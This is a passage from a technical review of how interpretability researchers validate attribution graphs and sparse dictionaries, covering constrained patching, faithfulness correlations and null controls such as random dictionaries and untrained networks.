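The replacement model is the original network with the reconstructions substituted for the MLP outputs. Attention works as usual, but each layer takes its input from the replacement model's own earlier layers, so errors can accumulate. With the largest dictionary, the research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, which excluded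 the easiest tokens.

The two models could disagree in this test, and a random dictionary would probably do far worse. The result is therefore good evidence that the features carry much of the information needed to predict the next token, but weak evidence that the replacement model uses that information in the same way as the original network.

### Why the local replacement model always matches

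A copy that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each of the others, at their values in the original network. They do the same with the denominators that the network uses to normalise its activations. Finally, they add an error term $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ to the transcoder's output TC(**x**) at each layer:

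$$\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) + \left[\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\right] = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$$

The local model now has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. As in the toy network with the merged feature, this would hold for any dictionary, even one with no features, so the match is not evidence about mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can differ elsewhere.

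The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\!\top} \mathbf{J}_{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's encoder direction and $\mathbf{J}_{\ell}$ is a matrix that describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry a vector from the source to the target. If the residual stream at a single token is the only route, $\mathbf{J}_{\ell}$ leaves the vector unchanged, and the weight is a sum of dot products between decoder and encoder directions. A source with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 has an edge of 1.5.

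Apart from constant offsets, a target's incoming edges add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Suppose the edges are 1.5 from a feature, 0.9 from a token and −0.4 from an error term, which total 2.0. A worse dictionary might give edges of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which also total 2.0. Checking the sum is useful for finding programming mistakes, but any dictionary would pass.

The split of the total between features and error terms is more informative. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt in four denoising steps. The model processes image and text in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Other features supplied 84% of the total for target features in the text stream, but 46% for those in the image stream, where error terms supplied 30%, the model's inputs supplied 12%, and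 the rest was lost to thresholds and pruning. Graphs for image features therefore leave much of the computation unexplained. Even a share of 100% would show only that the features reconstruct the activations well.

### Pruning and labelling

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the incoming shares add up to 1. If *N* is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

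$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

If a feature supplies 10% of an output's input directly, and half the input of a second feature that supplies another 40%, the first feature's total influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

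Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones into "supernodes", mostly by hand. This step relies on their judgement, whereas the edges are calculated with a formula. For example, in the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. From ordinary text examples, they had thought that one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but the plots showed that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, where no complete list of inputs exists.

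### The same output by a different mechanism

A copy is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it produces the same outputs as the original in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the analogy of sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by very different steps.

A small example shows how a cross-layer transcoder could learn the wrong steps. Suppose a network's input *x* is either 0 or 1. The MLP in layer 1 copies *x* to a second number, *m*, and the MLP in layer 2 copies *m* to the output *y*. A faithful transcoder would have one feature that reads *x* and writes *m*, and another that reads *m* and writes *y*.

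Another transcoder could use a single feature, G, that reads *x* in layer 1 and writes to both *m* and *y*. Both transcoders reconstruct every MLP output perfectly, so their error terms are zero. With *c* = 1 and *x* = 1, the penalty is 2λ tanh(1) ≈ 1.52λ for the two faithful features and λ tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89λ for G. Training therefore favours the transcoder with G, whose graph has no path from *m* to *y*.

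Now compare a second network in which layer 2 copies *x* directly to *y*. It has the same activations, so it could have the same transcoder, but for this network the graph is correct. The table gives *y* for *x* = 1:

| Change | Local replacement model | Network with *x* → *m* → *y* | Network with *x* → *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove what G writes in both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
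| Remove what G writes in layer 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing G's output from both layers gives the same result in both networks, because the experimenter sets *y* to zero directly. Changing only layer 1 lets the original layer 2 respond, and its response shows that the graph is wrong for the original network. Perturbing the original network can therefore be as uninformative as perturbing the replacement model if the perturbation covers too many layers.

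*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a Boolean toy model whose true mechanism is known. The transcoder represents multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits, but still matches the model's behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar difference between two of their own graphs, for the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph built with ordinary transcoders had a path through seven features for Copenhagen, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. In the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replaced the path, and the reinforcement was no longer visible. The shorter graph is easier to read and less likely to break because of one missing feature. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that it is unfaithful if the original network also uses this reinforcement.

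### Five tests in order of how much they borrow

The tests below run from those that borrow most from the dictionary to those that borrow least:

| Test | Supplied by the dictionary | Held fixed | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate features inside the local replacement model | The direction, the computation and the readout | Attention, normalisation and error terms | The researchers calculated the graph correctly |
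| Run the replacement model without error terms | The output of every MLP | Nothing | The features carry enough information for the output |
| Perturb the original network and read out other features | The direction and the readout | Attention, and the MLP outputs in the patched layers | Later steps in a path, given the attention patterns |
| Perturb the original network and measure its output | The direction | Nothing | The direction influences the output |
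| Change the prompt, or use a direction found by another method | Only the claim under test | Nothing | The claim holds in cases that the dictionary did not select |

Mazur and colleagues reject the first test because a perturbation in the local model is "by definition consistent with the graph". A minor exception is that a large perturbation can push features across their thresholds, after which the edges are no longer exact. But that would be a failure of the linear calculation and would not be evidence about the original network.

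### Writing and reading through the dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues' main validation experiments are of the third type. They perturb the original network, using a procedure that they call constrained patching:

1. They run the network normally and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. They multiply the activation of the chosen features, often by −1, and calculate how this changes the MLP outputs across a range of layers.
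3. They fix the MLP outputs in those layers at the changed values.
4. They run the original MLPs in all later layers, with attention patterns still frozen, and use the encoder to measure the other features.

Fixing the MLP outputs prevents double counting. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, its effect in layer 2 may cause its effect in layer 3, so adding both vectors during a normal run could apply the layer 3 effect twice. But fixed outputs also block indirect effects within the patched range, because the MLPs there can't respond to changes in earlier layers.

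The procedure almost guarantees that a direct edge will pass. The experimenter changes the activation along the source's decoder direction and measures the result along the target's encoder direction, and the product of these two directions defines the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the patch ends at the layer where the target reads its input, the edge is certain to pass. Effects further along a path are the real test. If A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but C and the word could stay the same.

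In one case study by Ameisen and colleagues, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from there to features for saying "DAG". Reversing the activation of the features for each word suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group labelled "say DA_". These effects on later features match the graph, and they are evidence for its steps because the experimenters did not set the later features directly.

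However, for each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues picked the layer range that most reduced the probability of "DAG". Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how this kind of selection inflates results in brain imaging. Here, it makes the size of the effect on "DAG" hard to interpret, because the reported figure is the largest of several. It has less effect on the pattern among the intermediate groups, because Ameisen and colleagues did not use that pattern to pick the range.

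They also found that setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they had to clamp them to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism, perhaps because other features have similar effects. This is plausible, but larger steps also move the network further from its normal activations. The first-order argument about steering also applies, so many other directions would have had a similar effect.

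Frozen attention restricts the tests further. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. Interventions showed that three "correct answer" features were crucial, probably because they affect where the model attends. A test with the same frozen attention as the graph could not have revealed this gap.

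### 36 + 59 = 98

The addition experiments show what a perturbation can confirm or refute. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the sum. The paths meet at features for the answer, 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the features further along the last-digit path also weakened, while those for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 with high confidence. When they instead suppressed the features for the 9 at the end of the second number, it answered 91. The idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself fits only the first answer, since 9 + 9 = 18 gives a last digit of 8, but 6 + 6 = 12 would give 92 in the second case. Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking explanations of this kind too seriously.

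One success and one failure are no reason to believe the "add the digit to itself" rule. If each intervention replaced the 5 with one of the other nine digits at random, the rule would still succeed at least once in two tries about 21% of the time.

The broader prediction, that the two paths are largely separate, did better. In both cases, the last digit changed and the first digit was still 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size path and left the last-digit path alone. These results would be unlikely if the network calculated the sum in one piece, so they are good evidence for separate paths. They are weaker evidence that these particular features are the units the network uses in the calculation.

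### Measuring mechanistic faithfulness

Selected cases cannot show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original network. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They used constrained patching over three layers, which guaranteed the direct part of the effect on some nearby features.

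Another test applies the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original network, along random directions, encoder directions or the outputs of earlier features, and compares how the activations change in later layers. This test depends less on the dictionary because it compares whole activation vectors and some of the directions are random.

One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the original network and the local model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement became much worse over several layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the frozen normalisation, which prevents the local model from rescaling a perturbation as the original network can. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

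This result matters most for long paths. Direct edges pass almost automatically, so the real evidence comes from the later steps, where the local model's predictions are least accurate. The successful case studies are consistent with this because they mostly checked whether groups of features went up or down, which is far easier than predicting the change in every activation.

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test in FLUX.1[schnell] without freezing attention. In each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features and ablated them one at a time in the original model. They measured the change in the encoder's input to each of the other 29 and compared it with the influence in the graph. The graphs came from their case studies, so the targets were not a random sample.

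The average rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, with individual graphs ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. The ordinary correlations were higher (0.77 and 0.74) because a few strong, well-predicted effects dominate them. Among weaker connections, features with the same predicted influence could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

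These correlations are better evidence than the same figures would be with attention frozen, because the original model could respond with new attention patterns. They share two limitations with the correlation of 0.72. Both teams compared absolute values, so mistaking excitation for suppression would not lower a graph's correlation. Neither team reports how well a simpler predictor, such as the source feature's activation, would have done on the same pairs. Ameisen and colleagues made that comparison for effects on the model's output, and influence in the graph predicted those effects better than activation or direct edges did.

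A replacement model can match the original network's output more closely without being more faithful to its mechanism. In the research model, larger dictionaries matched the next token more often but were slightly less faithful under perturbation. Mazur and colleagues' results for three image models also suggest this. In the table, output match is the average cosine similarity between the final latents (the compressed form of the image) with and without transcoders replacing 32 MLPs. The rank correlations are medians for graphs of image features.

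| Model | Output match | Rank correlation under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The model with the best output match has the least faithful graphs. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in architecture, number of denoising steps and choice of targets. But they are enough to show that output match cannot replace a perturbation test.

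### Does the graph add anything to the dictionary?

An intervention based on an attribution graph may succeed because the graph identified the right features, or because any sensible selection from the same dictionary would have worked. Mazur and colleagues tested which explanation was correct by changing the same number of features each time and varying only how they chose them.

FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw certain objects in red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as with "a white stop sign". The experimenters always suppressed one image feature for red and three text features. They chose the text features from the attribution graph in one condition, and in another they chose the three that were most often active together with the red feature. They generated 240 images in each condition, and an annotator judged the images without knowing which condition each came from.

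| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two conditions was not statistically significant. Most of the rise from 56.2% to 82.1% also occurred in the co-activation condition, which did not use the graph. Without that condition, the rise would have looked like strong support for the graph. The graph's clearer advantage was that its features destroyed the object less often.

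The graph had a larger advantage on the other two image models. Among images that would otherwise have been red, its features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases on FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7% on SD3.5-medium, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for co-activation. A vision-language model judged these results, and it had been more lenient than the human annotator about partly recoloured objects.

These comparisons are strong evidence that graphs contain useful information about influence, because both conditions use the same dictionary. They don't completely isolate the graph's contribution, though, because a fixed rule chose the co-activation features, while people picked features from the graph and could use the features' labels as well as the edges. The interventions also multiplied activations by −80, far outside the normal range, so their success does not show that the original network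 produces its red stop signs through the path in the graph.

Mazur and colleagues also used low-ranked features as a control when testing the graph for a feature that responds to reflections in water and mirrors. The graph's strongest source was another reflection feature one layer earlier. Suppressing it often weakened or removed the reflection while leaving the water or mirror intact. Suppressing two features from the same layer as this source, with about 1% as much direct influence, changed none of the 85 images. The graph could have failed this test, because its construction doesn't guarantee that a low-ranked feature will have no visible effect on the final image.

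### Planning ahead in Qwen-3

An attribution graph may show that a feature for a later word is active early on, but the model might not be using that feature to plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two conditions for saying that a model plans. The internal representation of a planned word or concept must cause the model to produce it at least two tokens later (forward planning), and must also cause the model to produce a context that suits the planned word (backward planning).

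The open Qwen-3 models were tested with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If a model has already selected "accountant", it should continue with "an" rather than "a". The largest model traced, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always produced "a".

The graphs contained features for the planned word that led to features for saying "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as planning-related if it directly promoted the planned word, or if at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts contained that word. When they set these features to zero, models that had correctly answered "an" did worse. When they multiplied the features by five where a model had wrongly answered "a", "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which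 is the more common article and perhaps the default.

This test depends much less on the dictionary than one that measures other features in the graph. The steering directions and the selection of features come from the dictionary, but the measured outcome is a word, and English grammar determines which word is correct. The selection also did not require a feature to promote "an", so it did not guarantee the effect on the article. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with random features that were active at the same point. Setting these features to zero occasionally made the answers worse, but multiplying them did not improve the answers.

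A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, because its decoder direction overlaps with the direction for that word. A control experiment tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all other features. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features. The control does not show that it passes through the specific "say a/an" features in the graph, because every possible intermediate feature was frozen at once. Testing that step would require freezing only the "say a/an" features.

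Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Anthropic researchers had previously found a "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that controlled both the rhyming word and the line leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen-3. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and amplified those for a rhyme from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy for ordinary rhyming, so the features met the first condition.

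For the second condition, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the line written under steering and the original line. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme again and let it complete each line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so steering had changed the line's wording but had not clearly made it a better lead-in to the new rhyme. They concluded that even the larger models do little backward planning over a whole line, although a few features seemed to be used for planning short phrases such as "in the night".

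### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, which is that they mostly use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses and then test them by perturbing the original network. A hypothesis can be true regardless of its source, and the network may not respond as predicted. For example, the answer 91 contradicted one account of how the model adds, and the couplets gave little support to the idea that Qwen-3 plans whole lines.

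This defence works when the reported test could have failed. It does not apply to a direct edge that the patching procedure guarantees, or to an effect size that was picked as the largest of several tries. It also requires researchers to report hypotheses that failed. Mazur and colleagues made about 150 graphs in an exploratory search, and say they chose which to keep by whether a graph suggested a testable hypothesis, not by whether its interventions later succeeded. Without such a rule, readers can't tell whether a few successful cases represent most graphs or only the best ones.

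Even an informative perturbation may not test whether the units are the right ones. A wrong unit, like the merged feature in the toy network, can pass the test on typical prompts and fail only on unusual ones.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature should be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger dictionaries tended to be less general. A box labelled "say during" in a graph would therefore contain different features for different prompts, and a successful perturbation on one prompt would not show that the same mechanism operates on another.

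## Controls with random dictionaries, untrained networks and planted features

Researchers can estimate how often false claims pass a test by running a null control, which is the same test applied to a case where the claim is false.

The best-known precedent in interpretability is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested methods meant to highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, and some methods still highlighted almost the same pixels, so those highlights depended little on what the classifier had learned.

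Researchers have since applied the idea to sparse dictionaries by randomising the dictionary, randomising the network it describes, or training dictionaries on artificial data that contains features they planted.

### What a null control can show

Suppose a claim is true for a share π of a dictionary's features. If true claims pass a test with probability $p_1$ and false ones with probability $p_0$, the overall pass rate is

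$$T = \pi\,p_1 + (1-\pi)\,p_0$$

If 90% of the features in a trained dictionary pass and 85% of those in a random dictionary do, the 85% is an estimate of $p_0$, the rate at which false claims pass. All the trained features could be real, with true claims passing 90% of the time. Or only a third could be real, with true claims always passing, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.85 = 0.9. When the two pass rates are this close, a pass is weak evidence that a feature is real, but the similarity doesn't show that the feature is false.

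Beating the null has limits too, since the merged feature "A with B" in the toy network would easily beat a random direction.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three baselines, each of which kept one part at or near its random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
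- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions never change, and training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features in each dictionary and 500 million tokens of training text. They repeated the comparison on layer 19 and on one layer of Llama 3 8B. They used several dictionary designs, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which use different rules to determine whether a feature is active.

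Korznikov and colleagues used four metrics: explained variance, an explanation score, sparse probing and RAVEL. Explained variance measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a dictionary that does no better than predicting the average activation. For the explanation score, a language model was given a description of a feature and judged whether the feature was active in each of 100 passages.

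Sparse probing tests whether a dictionary has a feature that tracks a known concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. For each concept, researchers pick the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a simple classifier on that feature's activation and measure its accuracy on other texts, where guessing gives 0.5. The labels come from outside the dictionary, but picking the best of many features raises the accuracy of even a random dictionary. In Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, while the best of 73,728 random vectors would reach about 0.09.

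RAVEL tests whether edits to features can change one fact without changing others. To make Gemma place Paris in Japan, the experimenters encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", replace some of the feature values for Paris with those for Tokyo, and decode the result. A training procedure chooses which features to replace. The final score averages two parts:

$$\text{RAVEL score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

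Cause measures how well the edit changes the intended fact, and isolation measures how well other facts survive, such as the language spoken in Paris. An edit that changes nothing has a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also scores 0.5. Scores can fall below 0.5 if a poor reconstruction damages other facts without producing the intended change.

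The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12, with about 160 active features per token.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
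| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder also had explanation scores close to those of the fully trained dictionary, at 0.88 against 0.90. About 30% of the frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7. With the JumpReLU design, explained variance was 0.85 for the trained dictionary, 0.79 for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.60 for the frozen encoder.

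According to the paper's introduction, the baselines match trained dictionaries on all four metrics, but no single baseline does. The soft-frozen decoder came close on reconstruction, explanations and RAVEL. The fully frozen decoder came close on sparse probing, scoring 0.69 against 0.72, but did much worse on reconstruction. On RAVEL, it scored 0.57 to 0.62 at the higher numbers of active features, where trained dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74. Choosing the best baseline separately for each metric makes random parts look more capable than they are.

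Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests also favored fully trained dictionaries. The tests covered 30 comparisons per metric, across two designs, three model layers and several ways of drawing the random values. Fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for one-feature probing and in 20 for RAVEL.

The soft-frozen decoder did better, scoring significantly below full training in only two of its six comparisons on one-feature probing and in none on RAVEL. However, each comparison had only three training runs per dictionary, and on layer 12 a RAVEL gap had to exceed about 0.08 to reach significance. These tests could easily have missed a modest advantage for full training.

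RAVEL scores differed little between dictionaries on the other two layers, ranging from 0.51 to 0.53 for the fully trained ones and from 0.48 to 0.52 for the baselines. One frozen baseline on Llama had an explained variance of 0 and performed at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. An edit with no effect would get a score close to these, so the similar scores on these layers probably mean that the edits worked poorly with every dictionary.

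### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

A decoder direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start **r** has the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is a unit vector perpendicular to **r**. Training is free to choose **u**, so the direction has a learned component of length 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint makes it practically impossible for the features to align with the network's own directions. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any given direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with one or more of the 73,728 random starts. This rules out an exact match, but a weaker match can still be far better than chance. If **u** pointed along one of the network's directions, the feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction, nearly 30 times the usual overlap of a random vector.

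They also tried stricter limits. The next table combines those results with the ones for fixed, uniformly random decoder directions.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Maximum learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
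| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

A learned component of at most 0.31 raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and RAVEL from 0.56 to 0.68. The soft-frozen decoder's good scores therefore show that small learned adjustments improve performance substantially, not that random directions are sufficient. Sparse probing scores hardly changed, so they are a poor measure of how much the decoder has learned.

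Small adjustments may also matter in ordinary training. One JumpReLU dictionary had an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most decoder directions were still close to their starting points, and 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionaries gain most of their reconstruction quality through such small adjustments, but do not claim to have confirmed the mechanism.

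The other baselines are also only partly random. A frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, and explanation scores depend only on the encoder. The frozen decoder in the first table also used random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they contain some information about the network. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

The frozen encoder is the most suitable of the three baselines as a null for explanation scores, because training cannot change the pattern each feature responds to. Its features scored much lower overall, although some had convincing descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. Random encoder directions can pick out related passages because the activations still come from a trained network, which may give similar vectors to related text.

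Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of the metrics, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders as a whole. Their data support that narrower conclusion, since the metrics can give high scores to dictionaries that are severely constrained in what they can learn. But they go too far when they say that performance on RAVEL cannot distinguish learned representations from coverage by random vectors, because the fully frozen decoder did clearly worse on layer 12.

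### An entirely random dictionary

A purer null uses a random encoder and a random decoder, with no training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built one to match a public dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He set its activation threshold so that about 125 features were active per token, as in the trained dictionary. In a second control, he kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each feature added another feature's direction.

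| Dictionary | Sparse probing, five features | Explanation score | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, with shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The trained dictionary beat the random one on all three metrics, by much more than the variation between repeated evaluations. On this evidence, training produces features that are easier to describe and more useful for targeted edits. But the random dictionary's scores were also high. On sparse probing, its accuracy was 0.744, and its advantage over guessing was about two-thirds of the trained dictionary's. Someone who saw only that accuracy might mistake the random dictionary for a weak but meaningful one.

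Shuffling the decoder left sparse probing and explanation scores unchanged, because neither metric uses the decoder. A dictionary could therefore pass both even if every feature's decoder direction were wrong. RAVEL detected the shuffling because its edits go through the decoder and must change the network's output.

Chanin also measured how much a dictionary's scores vary between evaluations with different random seeds. With samples of 200 features, the standard deviation of the explanation score was about 0.01. Korznikov and colleagues also sampled 200 features and evaluated each dictionary only once, so the difference between their scores of 0.88 and 0.90 could be noise.

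### Dictionaries of untrained networks

A random dictionary tests whether the dictionary's training matters, but not whether the features reflect anything the *network* learned, because the activations still come from a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore trained ordinary dictionaries on networks with random weights.

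They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | Weights inside the network | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, in the same way |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
| Before training | The model's actual starting values | The model's actual starting values |
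| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

Heap and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each layer they examined. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. This probability is 0.5 if the scorer guesses at random.

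For the largest model, the explanation scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while those of the noise control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks. The gap in explanation scores was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which is consistent with the wider gap in small models.

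The noise control kept the trained weights but gave a word like "the" a different vector each time it appeared, and its explanation scores dropped to chance. The randomised networks scored well despite their meaningless weights, and in them "the" had the same vector every time. Consistent token vectors therefore seem to be enough for a high average score, even if the network has learned nothing.

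Average scores hid a difference in what the features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples. This quantity, the entropy, is 0 if the feature is active only on "the", and 3 if its activity is spread equally over eight tokens. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later features depended less on particular words. In the randomised networks it tended to be lower, and features in later layers did not become more complex.

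Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, because it was consistently high in the noise control, whose features had no consistent relation to any token. High entropy is better evidence of an abstract feature when a description also predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and recommend developing better measures.

Heap and colleagues also discuss a reply to their own result, which is that random networks preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose the input vector is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of **z** are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

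$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few quantities in **z** are still present. A dictionary trained on the new vectors could recover these quantities, and its features could activate on the same words as before. Real transformers also have non-linear parts, but the residual stream helps carry each token's original vector forward.

On this account, the explanation scores from untrained networks are correct. If a feature is active on "the" and its description is "the word 'the'", the description is true and deserves a high score. But the score is not evidence that the feature reflects something the network learned to compute.

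Random networks may also create apparent structure, which would be less favourable for dictionaries. When Heap and colleagues passed dense random inputs through a small untrained network, dictionaries could describe the outputs nearly as sparsely as when the inputs had real sparse structure. Some of the sparsity in a network's activations could therefore come from its architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each process contributes to their results.

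The study covers one family of models and compares averages, so it doesn't show that trained and untrained networks have the same features. Heap and colleagues say that dictionaries may capture much more from trained networks. A researcher could test this for a particular feature with texts that use the same word in different senses. For example, a feature for river banks should respond to "bank" in a story about fishing but not in one about a loan, whereas a feature tied only to the word would respond in both.

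An untrained network is also an unsuitable null for many steering tests. Its output is incoherent even without steering, so if steering fails to make it write coherently about coffee, we learn little about how often a false label would pass the test in a trained model.

### Planted features

Researchers can test a dictionary against known variables by generating artificial activations from directions they chose, training the dictionary on those activations, and checking whether it finds the directions.

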